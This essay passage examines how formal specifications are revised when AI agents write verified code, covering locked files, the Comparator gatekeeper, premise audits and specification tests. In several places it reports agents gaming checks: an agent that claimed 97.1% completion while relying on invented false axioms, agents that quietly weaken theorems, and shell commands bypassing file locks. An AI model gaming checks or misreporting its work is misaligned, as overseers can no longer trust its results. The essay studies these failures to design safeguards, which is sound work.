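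An agent can write the proofs of both implications and a proof checker can confirm them, so a reviewer doesn't have to take the agent's word that an edit is harmless. The comparison has to cover definitions, such as `owner`, as well as the contracts, just as it does after an update to the proof tool. If a contract lists the memory a routine may modify, the reviewer also needs to check that the new list is no longer than the old one. Passing the test doesn't make a contract right, since both versions may be equally wrong.

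### When neither version implies the other

A new feature usually fails this test, and should, because somebody wants the program to behave differently. The rule for `read` has no precondition in either version, so the test reduces to whether the new rule implies the old one:

```
old:  read(u, d) succeeds  ⇔  u = owner(d)
new:  read(u, d) succeeds  ⇔  u = owner(d)  or  u ∈ shared(d)
```

If Ana has shared a report with Ben, the new rule requires Ben's read to succeed and the old rule requires it to fail. Neither implies the other. But the team can still prove a limited agreement, like the one Amazon's engineers can prove for policies that don't use a new operator. Here the two rules agree whenever nothing is shared:

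```
for every u and d with shared(d) = ∅:
    old rule allows u to read d  ⇔  new rule allows u to read d
```

The proof takes one step, since nobody is a member of an empty list. Every list is empty on the day of the upgrade, so the upgrade by itself changes nobody's access.

The agreement theorem doesn't cover documents that somebody has shared. Suppose an agent, or a tired engineer, had written this rule instead:

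```
read(u, d) succeeds  ⇔  u = owner(d)  or  shared(d) ≠ ∅
```

It also agrees with the old rule whenever nothing is shared. But as soon as Ana shares the report with Ben, the whole company can read it.

The cases where the versions differ therefore need statements of their own. One would be that a person who is neither the owner nor on the list cannot read the document. Another concerns how people get onto the list:

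```
if a step adds anyone to shared(d),
then the owner of d requested that step
```

Without this second statement, Ben could add Carla to the list of a document he doesn't own, and `read` would correctly let her in. The statement also settles whether colleagues may pass a document on, which the original request left open. The checker can confirm that an implementation obeys the statement, but the company has to decide whether it wants that rule.

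### Files the agent may not edit

The simplest safeguard is to stop the agent from changing the specification. In *Maestro* (2026), a system of cooperating agents for Lean, the agent that writes code may edit only the text between certain markers, so it cannot change the specification or the theorem to be proved. Agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* work from specifications that people and reviewing agents have approved and then frozen, and a program blocks attempts to write to those files.

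Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) show in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* why a program should enforce such limits. They had agents write proofs for curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that Signal uses. In an early version of their system, a program checked after every round that the contracts under proof were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. Two other rules, against inventing axioms and against breaking proofs in other modules, appeared only in the agent's instructions. The contracts stayed intact through all 451 rounds. The agent reported that it had closed 97.1% of the obligations, but an audit found 11 proofs that rested on invented axioms and five that had broken proofs elsewhere. Ten of the 11 axioms were false. One stated, with no precondition, that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve.

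The agent had not needed to cheat, since the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties in a fresh session for $45. Sun and colleagues then turned the other rules into automatic checks, and Claude Fable 5 completed the library's internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours at a recorded cost of about $467.

That later system locks the contracts of the library's public functions and lets the agent write the internal specifications. This is safe because the public contracts pass only if everything beneath them does. If the agent weakens an internal lemma, the lemma will no longer support the function above it. Wang set a similar boundary for Codex, between lemmas and definitions.

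A lock protects a specification from unauthorised edits, but it doesn't make it right. If Wang had locked CertiGC's definitions, Codex could not have replaced the invariant or removed the leftover condition. Locks can also be bypassed. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports that when a security engineer attacked his own safeguards, ordinary shell commands changed frozen files that the editing tools had protected, until he fixed this.

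An agent that may not edit a specification still needs a way to report that the specification is wrong. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, the agent can report a conflict and give evidence for it, but cannot resolve it. Sun and colleagues let the agent end an attempt by declaring an internal specification false, but their program accepts the declaration only with a counterexample that the verifier has checked. During the main run, the agent used such a counterexample to correct one of its own intermediate specifications. For `delete_user`, the counterexample would be a store where Ben is on one sharing list when an administrator deletes him. An administrator can understand that case without reading any proofs, and can say what should happen.

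Other systems give the model more freedom. After a code change, *FM-Agent* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether each affected function's specification needs an update, and passes any change on to that function's callees. The model sees the developer's goal and the new source code. This saves effort where nobody has approved a specification, but the model could adjust the specification to fit a bug in the code. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts each specification edit in structured English, and an engineer approves the edit before the model changes any code. The repository's tests, not a formal proof, then check the result.

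### A gatekeeper for theorem statements

Instead of guarding the files, a team can let the agent edit what it likes and check the finished proof against a statement that people have approved. Reservoir's *Comparator*, a tool for Lean, works this way. The team writes a "challenge" file that contains the theorem and its definitions but no proof. The agent supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox so that the solution cannot tamper with the check, and then confirms three things:

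- The theorem in the solution is the same as in the challenge, including every definition that its statement uses.
- The proof uses only axioms on an approved list.
- Lean's checker accepts the proof.

This would catch an added precondition, a redefined `owner` and an invented axiom, however the agent had introduced them. It also spares people from reading the proof, which matters for developments as large as the Signal proofs that Kohli and Chaudhuri describe. Other projects add a review after the mechanical checks. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) runs five checks on each finished proof, two of them aimed at proofs that pass the mechanical tests but are not genuine. It warns that failing agents may quietly edit the theorem or assume the goal as an axiom. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*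 (2026) has a fresh reviewer examine each candidate proof and ties acceptance to that exact proof, so an agent cannot have one proof reviewed and submit another.

Comparing an AI's work with a challenge file is reliable only if the challenge file states the intended theorem. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one participant calls generating these files automatically from an AI's work "an easy trap for correctness". If the agent had weakened the theorem and a program then copied that theorem into the challenge file, the two files would match and the comparison would miss the change.

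The tool also protects less when the team leaves a definition for the agent to fill in. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge to settle whether a conjecture is true or false. The agent must define an answer and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to it. It could define the answer as the conjecture itself, which would make the proof trivial. In the document store, a team might leave the agent to define when an owner may share. If the agent defined it as "never", every theorem about keeping outsiders out would hold, but nobody could share anything.

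When a requirement changes, the gatekeeper rejects even correct proofs of the new requirement until somebody updates the challenge file. That edit is the specification revision, so the comparisons between old and new versions belong there.

### Old theorems, premises and tests

General theorems, such as Amazon's theorem that a deny overrides any allow, also protect against mistakes in a revised specification, as long as the agent may repair their proofs but not reword them or add a hypothesis. When the document store adds sharing, "an owner can always read their own documents" can stay unchanged, but "nobody but the owner can read a document" needs new wording, and people should approve it.

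This protects only the consequences that somebody thought to state. For example, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* has a frozen specification for a checker of solvers' verdicts, which guarantees that any proof the checker accepts is valid. A hypothetical checker with a hidden trigger that made it reject valid proofs would still meet the specification, and so would one that copied its input to an extra output channel. Every theorem derived from the specification would hold for these checkers too, so someone has to read the specification and ask what it leaves out.

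In an audit of premises, like the one in CertiGC, the auditor starts from the outermost theorem and checks who ensures that each assumption is true. Listing the axioms is not enough, because the leftover condition in CertiGC was an ordinary precondition, which a tool that lists only axioms would not have reported. The auditor also has to check that the assumptions can all hold together in a situation that users care about. A single example would have exposed the problem in CertiGC, because a heap in which an object in generation 2 points to one in generation 0 violates the old invariant. The audit misses assumptions that nobody wrote down, such as the assumption that an account number belongs to one person forever. It also has to be repeated after later revisions, since a new feature can make a true premise false.

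Examples can test the whole specification in the same way. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, describe a contract that a language model wrote for a Java method. The method swaps upper and lower case letters and returns any other character unchanged. The contract accepts only characters between `A` and `z`, and its postcondition is:

```
if c is lowercase, the result is some uppercase letter
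```

The verifier accepts this, but the precondition excludes inputs such as `+`, which the method handles correctly. The postcondition would allow `b` to become `Q` and an uppercase letter to become anything.

Spec-Harness runs four kinds of test on a method's contract. It checks whether the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects those that make the method fail, and whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects altered ones. It scores each kind of test separately, so an agent can tell which clause to change and whether to strengthen or weaken it. Of nearly 15,000 contracts that a verifier had accepted, most written by language models, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. Some of the models were old, and newer ones would probably do better. When Codex and Claude Code received the scores as feedback, they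 wrote adequate contracts for more tasks, as measured on tests they had not seen.

Misu and colleagues take the expected outputs from a reference implementation. After a requirement changes, the existing code is the wrong reference because it still implements the old requirement, so the examples have to come from the new one. Even good examples cover only the cases someone chose.

Applied to four faults, the safeguards overlap less than one might expect:

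| Fault | Locked files | Gatekeeper | Old theorems | Premise audit | Tests of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent adds a precondition to `delete_user` without permission | Caught | Caught | Caught if a theorem covers deletion | Caught | Caught if a test deletes someone on a sharing list |
| People approve the rule with `shared(d) ≠ ∅` | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if a test includes a third person |
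| An obsolete condition survives, as in CertiGC | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught if a test uses mutable data |
| The account service reuses numbers | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed unless someone wrote the assumption down | Missed |

Locked files and gatekeepers are the easiest safeguards to automate, but they stop only unauthorised changes. Tests can catch a bad revision that people have approved, provided the tests are independent of whoever drafted it. Chechik and colleagues record a concern about bias when one model generates both code and specification, and their seminar's participants wanted a variety of models for cross-checking. Almost all the agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, including the reviewers, used the same model, and the article acknowledges that working in separate sessions does not make their errors independent. If one model misread the sharing request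 and wrote the rule, the code and the tests, all three could contain the same error, that sharing a document opens it to everyone. A test simple enough to put to Ana would expose it: after she shares a report with Ben, should Carla be able to open it?

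## Whether revising specifications becomes the lasting human work

Ana can answer that question in a moment, but somebody has to think of asking it, and then think of the next one when the product changes again. If AI systems do the proofs, this is the kind of work left for people. Whether most of it comes at the start of a project or in the years afterwards depends partly on what counts as specification. The accounts of seL4's first version show how much. Klein and colleagues give the effort for each layer:

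| Layer | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 |
| Executable specification, including the Haskell prototype | 24 |
| C code | 2 |
| Proofs specific to seL4 | 132 (11 person-years) |

Excluding the proofs leaves 30 person-months of work. If only the abstract specification counts, specification takes 4 of those months, or 13%, and most of the rest is programming, which AI can also do. If the executable specification counts as well, specification takes 28 months, or 93%, and people have little else to do.

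The 24 months spent on the executable specification can reasonably be counted as specification work or left out. The executable specification is a formal statement in logic, and the team proved the C code against it. But it describes how the kernel works, down to priority queues that no user ever sees, and an AI could now choose such details itself as long as the result satisfied the abstract specification. However, the 24 months also included design, documentation and testing, and the designers ran real user programs on the prototype in a simulator to see how the kernel behaved. The verification team developed the abstract specification only after a first, limited Haskell kernel existed, so its four months started from many decisions that others had already made. Deciding what the kernel should do took somewhere between 4 and 28 months, and the accounts aren't detailed enough to narrow that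 range.

Klein and colleagues also estimated that a similar verification of a new kernel with the same methods would take 6 person-years for the proofs, instead of 11, and 8 for the kernel and proofs together. That leaves about 2 person-years for specification, design and code, not much less than the 2.5 they had spent. So even before AI, they expected experience to save much more on proofs than on the other work.

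### When revision overtakes first writing

A simple model compares the two kinds of work. Let W be the human effort of writing a specification for the first time, n the number of revisions a year, and c the human effort that each revision takes. After t years, people have spent W on first writing and n × c × t on revision. Revision has overtaken writing when

```
t  >  W / (n × c)
```

The seL4 team's figures for designing and implementing two features can serve as values for c. The table uses invented frequencies and assumes 20 working days in a month.

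| Kind of feature | c | Assumed frequency | Break-even if W is 4 person-months | Break-even if W is 28 person-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, like the batching call | 1 day | Monthly | 7 years | 47 years |
| Large, like interrupts and address spaces | About 3 person-months | Every two years | 3 years | 19 years |

seL4's proof is now 17 years old, so for this kernel the answer could go either way. The values of c include coding, which makes them too high for a team that leaves the coding to an AI. Lower values would push the break-even point later.

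Published records supply some of these numbers. W is available for seL4 and for some small specifications. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts took several person-weeks to write and review specifications of 164 short programs, or an hour or two each. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues) puts a formal model of a real system at months to years of expert effort. The best figures for c are from Cedar, where adding a feature to the model took between 1 and 26 days, including the time to update the proofs. The least documented number is n. It is close to zero for HMAC, and the good counts for s2n and AWS-LC are of proof repairs. None of these systems has all three numbers.

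Some results don't depend on the missing numbers. If AI makes first writing a times quicker and revision b times quicker, the break-even point moves to (b/a) × W/(n × c). Equal gains cancel out, so the break-even point moves only if AI speeds up one more than the other. If proofs took less effort, n would probably also rise, because teams would accept more changes. The seL4 team, for example, put off some changes, such as a faster response to interrupts, because of the proofs they would have needed.

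The formula also leaves out the effort of noticing that a revision is due. Somebody has to read the hardware notices and follow what the account service is doing, even in a year when nothing needs changing. If this takes effort m each year, the break-even point becomes W/(n × c + m). Even a specification that never changes can take more effort to maintain than to write, if it stays in use long enough.

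Most verified software is currently new, which increases the share of human work spent writing specifications rather than revising them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand. Even if the number of verified systems merely doubles every year, people write one new specification for each existing one they maintain, and revision takes more of their time only if revising a specification for a year takes longer than writing it did. Once growth stops and new systems only replace old ones, revision takes more time if a typical system stays in use for longer than W/(n × c) years, where W is the time spent writing its specification and n × c is the time spent revising it each year. This condition is much easier to meet, so revision could become the larger share of the work simply because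 the field stops growing, with no change in what AI can do.

### Only people can say what they now want

The argument that specification work will stay with people and keep recurring rests on the idea that requirements come from people's decisions. An AI could read all of a company's code, documents and e-mail and guess what `delete_user` should do about sharing lists. But the guess is right only if the company agrees, and the company may not have an opinion until somebody asks. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the verification company Runtime Verification, give the example of a queue that several threads use at once. Before proving anything about it, somebody has to choose which property matters (memory safety, say, or first-in, first-out order) and whether to assume that memory allocation can fail or that callbacks can re-enter the queue. Tolmach and Klaus conclude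 that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck.

A team can later change its mind on any of these points. It might start with strict first-in, first-out order and then want urgent messages to overtake others. No proof failure would prompt this change, and nothing in the old code would show how urgent a message has to be to do so.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects specification to become the core engineering discipline. He also raises the political question of who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system, where the specification encodes values. Such questions can reopen after they are settled, for example when a new electoral law passes. Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that a specification's fitness for its purpose depends on the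 world outside the program, so a better programming language can do little about it.

These writers, though, are mostly concerned with getting a specification right, and much less with changing it years later. Tolmach and Klaus discuss writing and reviewing specifications. De Moura mentions revising one when an attempted proof shows that it was wrong, and he calls each verified component "a permanent public good", which fits a compression library better than the document store. Kleppmann asks how we know that the proved properties are the ones we cared about. That question applies again after every change, but his argument compares writing a specification with writing a proof by hand.

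In *Beyond Code*, the report of a workshop on AI and software engineering, Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026) come closest to an argument about revision. They also expect the bottleneck to move to envisioning and specifying systems, but they warn of a "maintenance deficit" in which nobody remembers the reasons behind a generated system's design and later teams lose the ability to change it. They want tools that record how users' intentions became specifications, how people refined them, and why.

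In the document store, a later team might notice that restored users have lost their shared access, and decide that `delete_user` should stop clearing the lists. If nobody had recorded that clearing them also protects against reused numbers, the change would look like an improvement. Lost reasons raise c in the model, because anyone revising a specification must first find out what the old wording was for.

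### AI drafts the revision and people approve it

People could make all of these decisions without writing any logic. Kleppmann imagines agents translating between formal and natural language, and thinks the risk of losing subtleties in the process is manageable. A person would say what should change, the agent would revise the specification, and the person would review a few consequences of the revision and approve them.

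There is good evidence that models can write correct specifications for small programs. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), models wrote contracts for 110 Dafny programs, with test cases as a check, and 106 of the contracts were logically equivalent to those that experts had written. Three of the other four had preconditions that were too weak, including one that omitted the English description's requirement that the array be non-empty. The fourth had a postcondition that was too strong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after the researchers added tests that a correct contract must reject and told it which ones it had wrongly accepted.

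With this method, people contribute examples that anyone at the company can judge, like the one about Ana's report. If a revision requires nothing else of people, c falls to minutes.

Another version of the argument is that much verified software won't need revising, because people will verify properties that last. The best example is lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote in Lean. Its main theorem, slightly simplified, is:

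```
if data is smaller than 1 GB:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents repeatedly optimised lean-zip while Lean rechecked the proof after each change. Nobody could accept an optimisation that broke the proof until the proof worked again. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation, although other libraries were faster still. The guarantee stayed the same throughout these changes. Anthropic's no-crash theorems for 123 libraries are similar, since users will never want a library to crash.

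But the theorem about lean-zip lasts partly because it requires so little. It would still hold if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, though the files would not get any smaller. Something outside the proof, here a benchmark, has to keep the library useful. Lorica also describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that passed every test. A team can add a theorem for each such case, but then it has to decide again what it wants.

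The theorem also has a 1 GB limit. De Moura explains that an AI chose it because it was enough to complete the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. If users begin to compress larger files, the theorem won't cover them, and someone will have to revise the statement. In this case, asking an agent to remove the limit would take a minute, provided that someone had read the theorem closely enough to notice it.

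Approval also gets less reliable as there is more to approve. Burns and colleagues warn that people who review large AI-written changes get tired and tend to trust the machine, and so miss subtle faults. Supporters can reply that a revision gives reviewers less to read than a new specification does. An agent can prove which guarantees carry over from the old version and list the cases where the two versions differ, so the reviewer has to judge only those cases.

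### Limits outside the specification

Keles is optimistic about formal verification, but he doubts that specifications are the only difficulty. A proof needs no human review, but the rest of the trusted base does. He finds a bug report much easier to trust, because a person can follow it. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved about it.

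*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib turned up a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. No revision of the zlib specification would have removed this bug.

The company Galois sees incompatible formal models as the main obstacle. According to its *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, researchers have produced dozens of formal definitions of C, memory and concurrency that don't fit together, so a guarantee proved in one system often can't support a proof in another. Galois wants one shared definition for each major language, verified compilers that match the performance of today's compilers, and common foundations for verification tools.

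One reply is that this work is large but shared. In *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, Runtime Verification reports running all of the Linux kernel's Rust code, about 92,000 lines, through the stage that extracts code for verification in Lean. It found no failures due to features of the Rust language. Of 28 whole packages that failed, 27 failed because nobody had yet modelled the kernel's internal interface. Once somebody has written that model, everyone who verifies a Linux driver can use it.

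The other reply is that models of the environment need revising too. Galois writes of "finishing" the definitions, but CompCert's developers have corrected theirs repeatedly over many years, and each new processor brings new behaviour. This is maintenance of D, and it differs from maintenance of S only in that a model of a processor can be tested against the processor itself. An agent can run the same instructions on both and compare the results, and Tolmach and Klaus recommend a similar comparison between a program and its formal model. No such experiment can show whether Ana's colleagues should be able to pass her report on. So the work on D may be larger, but AI can probably take over more of it.

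Keles also questions whether requirements can always be decided. He compares software to a car. The engine is like a database, with a simple interface and a clear idea of what it should do. The seat is like a user interface, because designers have guidelines and customers have demands, but there is no formula for a good seat. He thinks that the closer software is to its users, the less sense it makes to speak of correctness in general, though one can always state some correct attributes.

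If he is right, many changes in what people want will never reach a formal specification, and people will deal with them by trying things out. In the document store, the rule for `read` belongs to the engine, while the clarity of the "share" button belongs to the seat. The button also affects privacy, since a confusing one can expose a report as effectively as a wrong rule. The verified part of a system might then need few revisions, while people kept revising the rest without proofs.

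### Matching a specification to existing code

The arguments about AI revising specifications are the easiest of these to test, because researchers have measured how well models write specifications. The results vary a good deal and depend heavily on what the model can compare its draft with.

A specification of an existing system can be checked against that system. *SysMoBench* tests how well models write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems, from the source code of 11 real systems, including a lock in an operating system and the Raft implementation in the database Etcd. An automatic evaluator checks whether each specification compiles and whether a tool that explores its possible states can run it. It then compares the specification with recorded steps of the real system (conformance) and tests whether the required invariants hold.

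In 2025, the best models did well on a simple lock and badly on Raft. When the researchers repeated the test with newer models, as SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+* reports, the specifications scored close to 100% on syntax, but only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. The models tended to write down the textbook version of a system. For ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs and whose servers elect a leader by voting, Claude Sonnet wrote something like the first line here, where the real code does the second:

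```
specification:  votes = votes ∪ {new vote}
real code:      votes[sender] = new vote
```

In the real system, a server's new vote replaces its old one. The specification keeps both, so the count can include a vote that the server has withdrawn. Another rule in the specification prevents a server from handling any message from a later round of voting. In every election, real servers receive such messages, move their clocks forward, and then handle them.

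The 46% score came from models working without an agent's tools. In the same study, Claude Code and Codex, agents that can explore the code for themselves, were already good at this kind of modelling, and the study's own agent, Specula, achieved full conformance and invariant scores on all the current tasks. Keeping a specification in step with working code, or a hardware model in step with a chip, therefore looks like maintenance that agents can take over. Incomplete recordings still leave gaps. In one run, a certain lock operation was never used, so there were no steps to compare.

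And after a requirement changes, the recordings still show the old behaviour.

### Matching a specification to a written requirement

A revision usually starts from a request in English. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents turn English into logic, using 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The agents wrote preconditions and postconditions for Verus, and the researchers made these executable to run them on test cases. Some of the cases were inputs that contestants had designed to break other people's solutions.

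In one example, the task is to find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the answer is 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that requires only that the result point to a 20 also accepts 3. Other faulty specifications reject −1, the correct answer when the number is missing, or omit the requirement that the list be sorted.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, while other frontier models managed 51.1 to 57.8%. The agents sometimes failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Newer models would probably do better than these, which date from May 2026. But a language model that judged the specifications in place of the tests missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. That weakens the idea that one AI could draft a revision and another approve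 it, at least without examples.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 model-generated files for 762 tasks. Only 42.3% of the files that Verus accepted passed three further checks without a warning. The checks looked for vacuous contracts, tested each contract on examples, and compared it with a reference contract. One contract, for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to belong to the collection. For the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would have accepted [9].

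The 42.3% is a low estimate of how many contracts were right, because the comparison counts a warning whenever Verus fails to prove equivalence, even if the contracts are equivalent. Some of the reference contracts were also unreliable. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 that looked suspicious and judged 36 of them probably defective. When they restored a guarantee missing from one reference, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had disagreed with it were equivalent to the corrected version.

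So models can also find errors in specifications that people have accepted. In 84.1% of the cases where the comparison raised a warning, the generated contract seemed to require more than the reference. Verus had accepted these contracts, so the code met the extra requirements. Either the reference had left something out, or the model had made incidental behavior of the code a requirement. A person has to decide which, because an unwanted requirement will make later changes harder.

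Low scores can also mislead. In Yang, Li and colleagues' study of specifications in Rocq, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 28.05%. But a specification passed only if a model could prove in Rocq that it accepted the correct answers. When the same prover worked on the experts' own specifications, only 30.49% passed, less than three points more. The ranking of the models is still informative, but the low absolute scores mostly reflect how hard these proofs were for models from late 2025.

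The Dafny study, which reported 96.4%, differs in that its programs were small and test cases were available while the models worked. This suggests that good examples contribute substantially to the reliability of model-written specifications. When requirements change, people would have to supply new examples.

### Matching a specification to a changed wish

All of these benchmarks give the model a fixed target, but part of revising a specification is working out what the new requirements are. *SpecBench* comes closer to testing this. It tests agents on the stage where experts review a proposal for a complex system and turn it into careful requirements, because first proposals are often incomplete and flawed. But it covers only revision before the specification is accepted, not in the years afterwards.

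Models may find changing a specification harder than writing a first draft. Tolmach and Klaus describe an experiment by Cornish and colleagues in which a model had to translate a deliberately wrong step of algebra into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and the false claim passes. Cornish and colleagues found such silent corrections in every specially trained model they tested, and most of all in those best at translating correct statements.

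The ZooKeeper specification went wrong in a similar way, with the model writing what it expected to find. A changed requirement often looks like a mistake to anyone who knows the old one. If a new law lets auditors read every document, it contradicts the store's long-advertised theorem, and a model biased toward consistency might quietly limit auditors to documents shared with them. This is a guess based on the two findings, and nobody seems to have tested it.

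The direct evidence on revision comes from individual cases. CertiGC supports the view that AI can draft revisions, since Codex proposed the new invariant and Wang approved it. But his prompts covered proofs as well as definitions, so counting them doesn't give a value for c.

AI could also take over some of what people did there. Burns and colleagues call for models that question users to clear up ambiguities and bring out hidden assumptions. Before anyone wrote the sharing rule, such an agent could have asked whether Ben may pass on Ana's report. If it also read the account service's release notes, it could ask what should happen to David's payslips now that his number is about to go to somebody else. The company would then have less to notice and write, but it would still have to answer the questions and find someone with the authority to do so.
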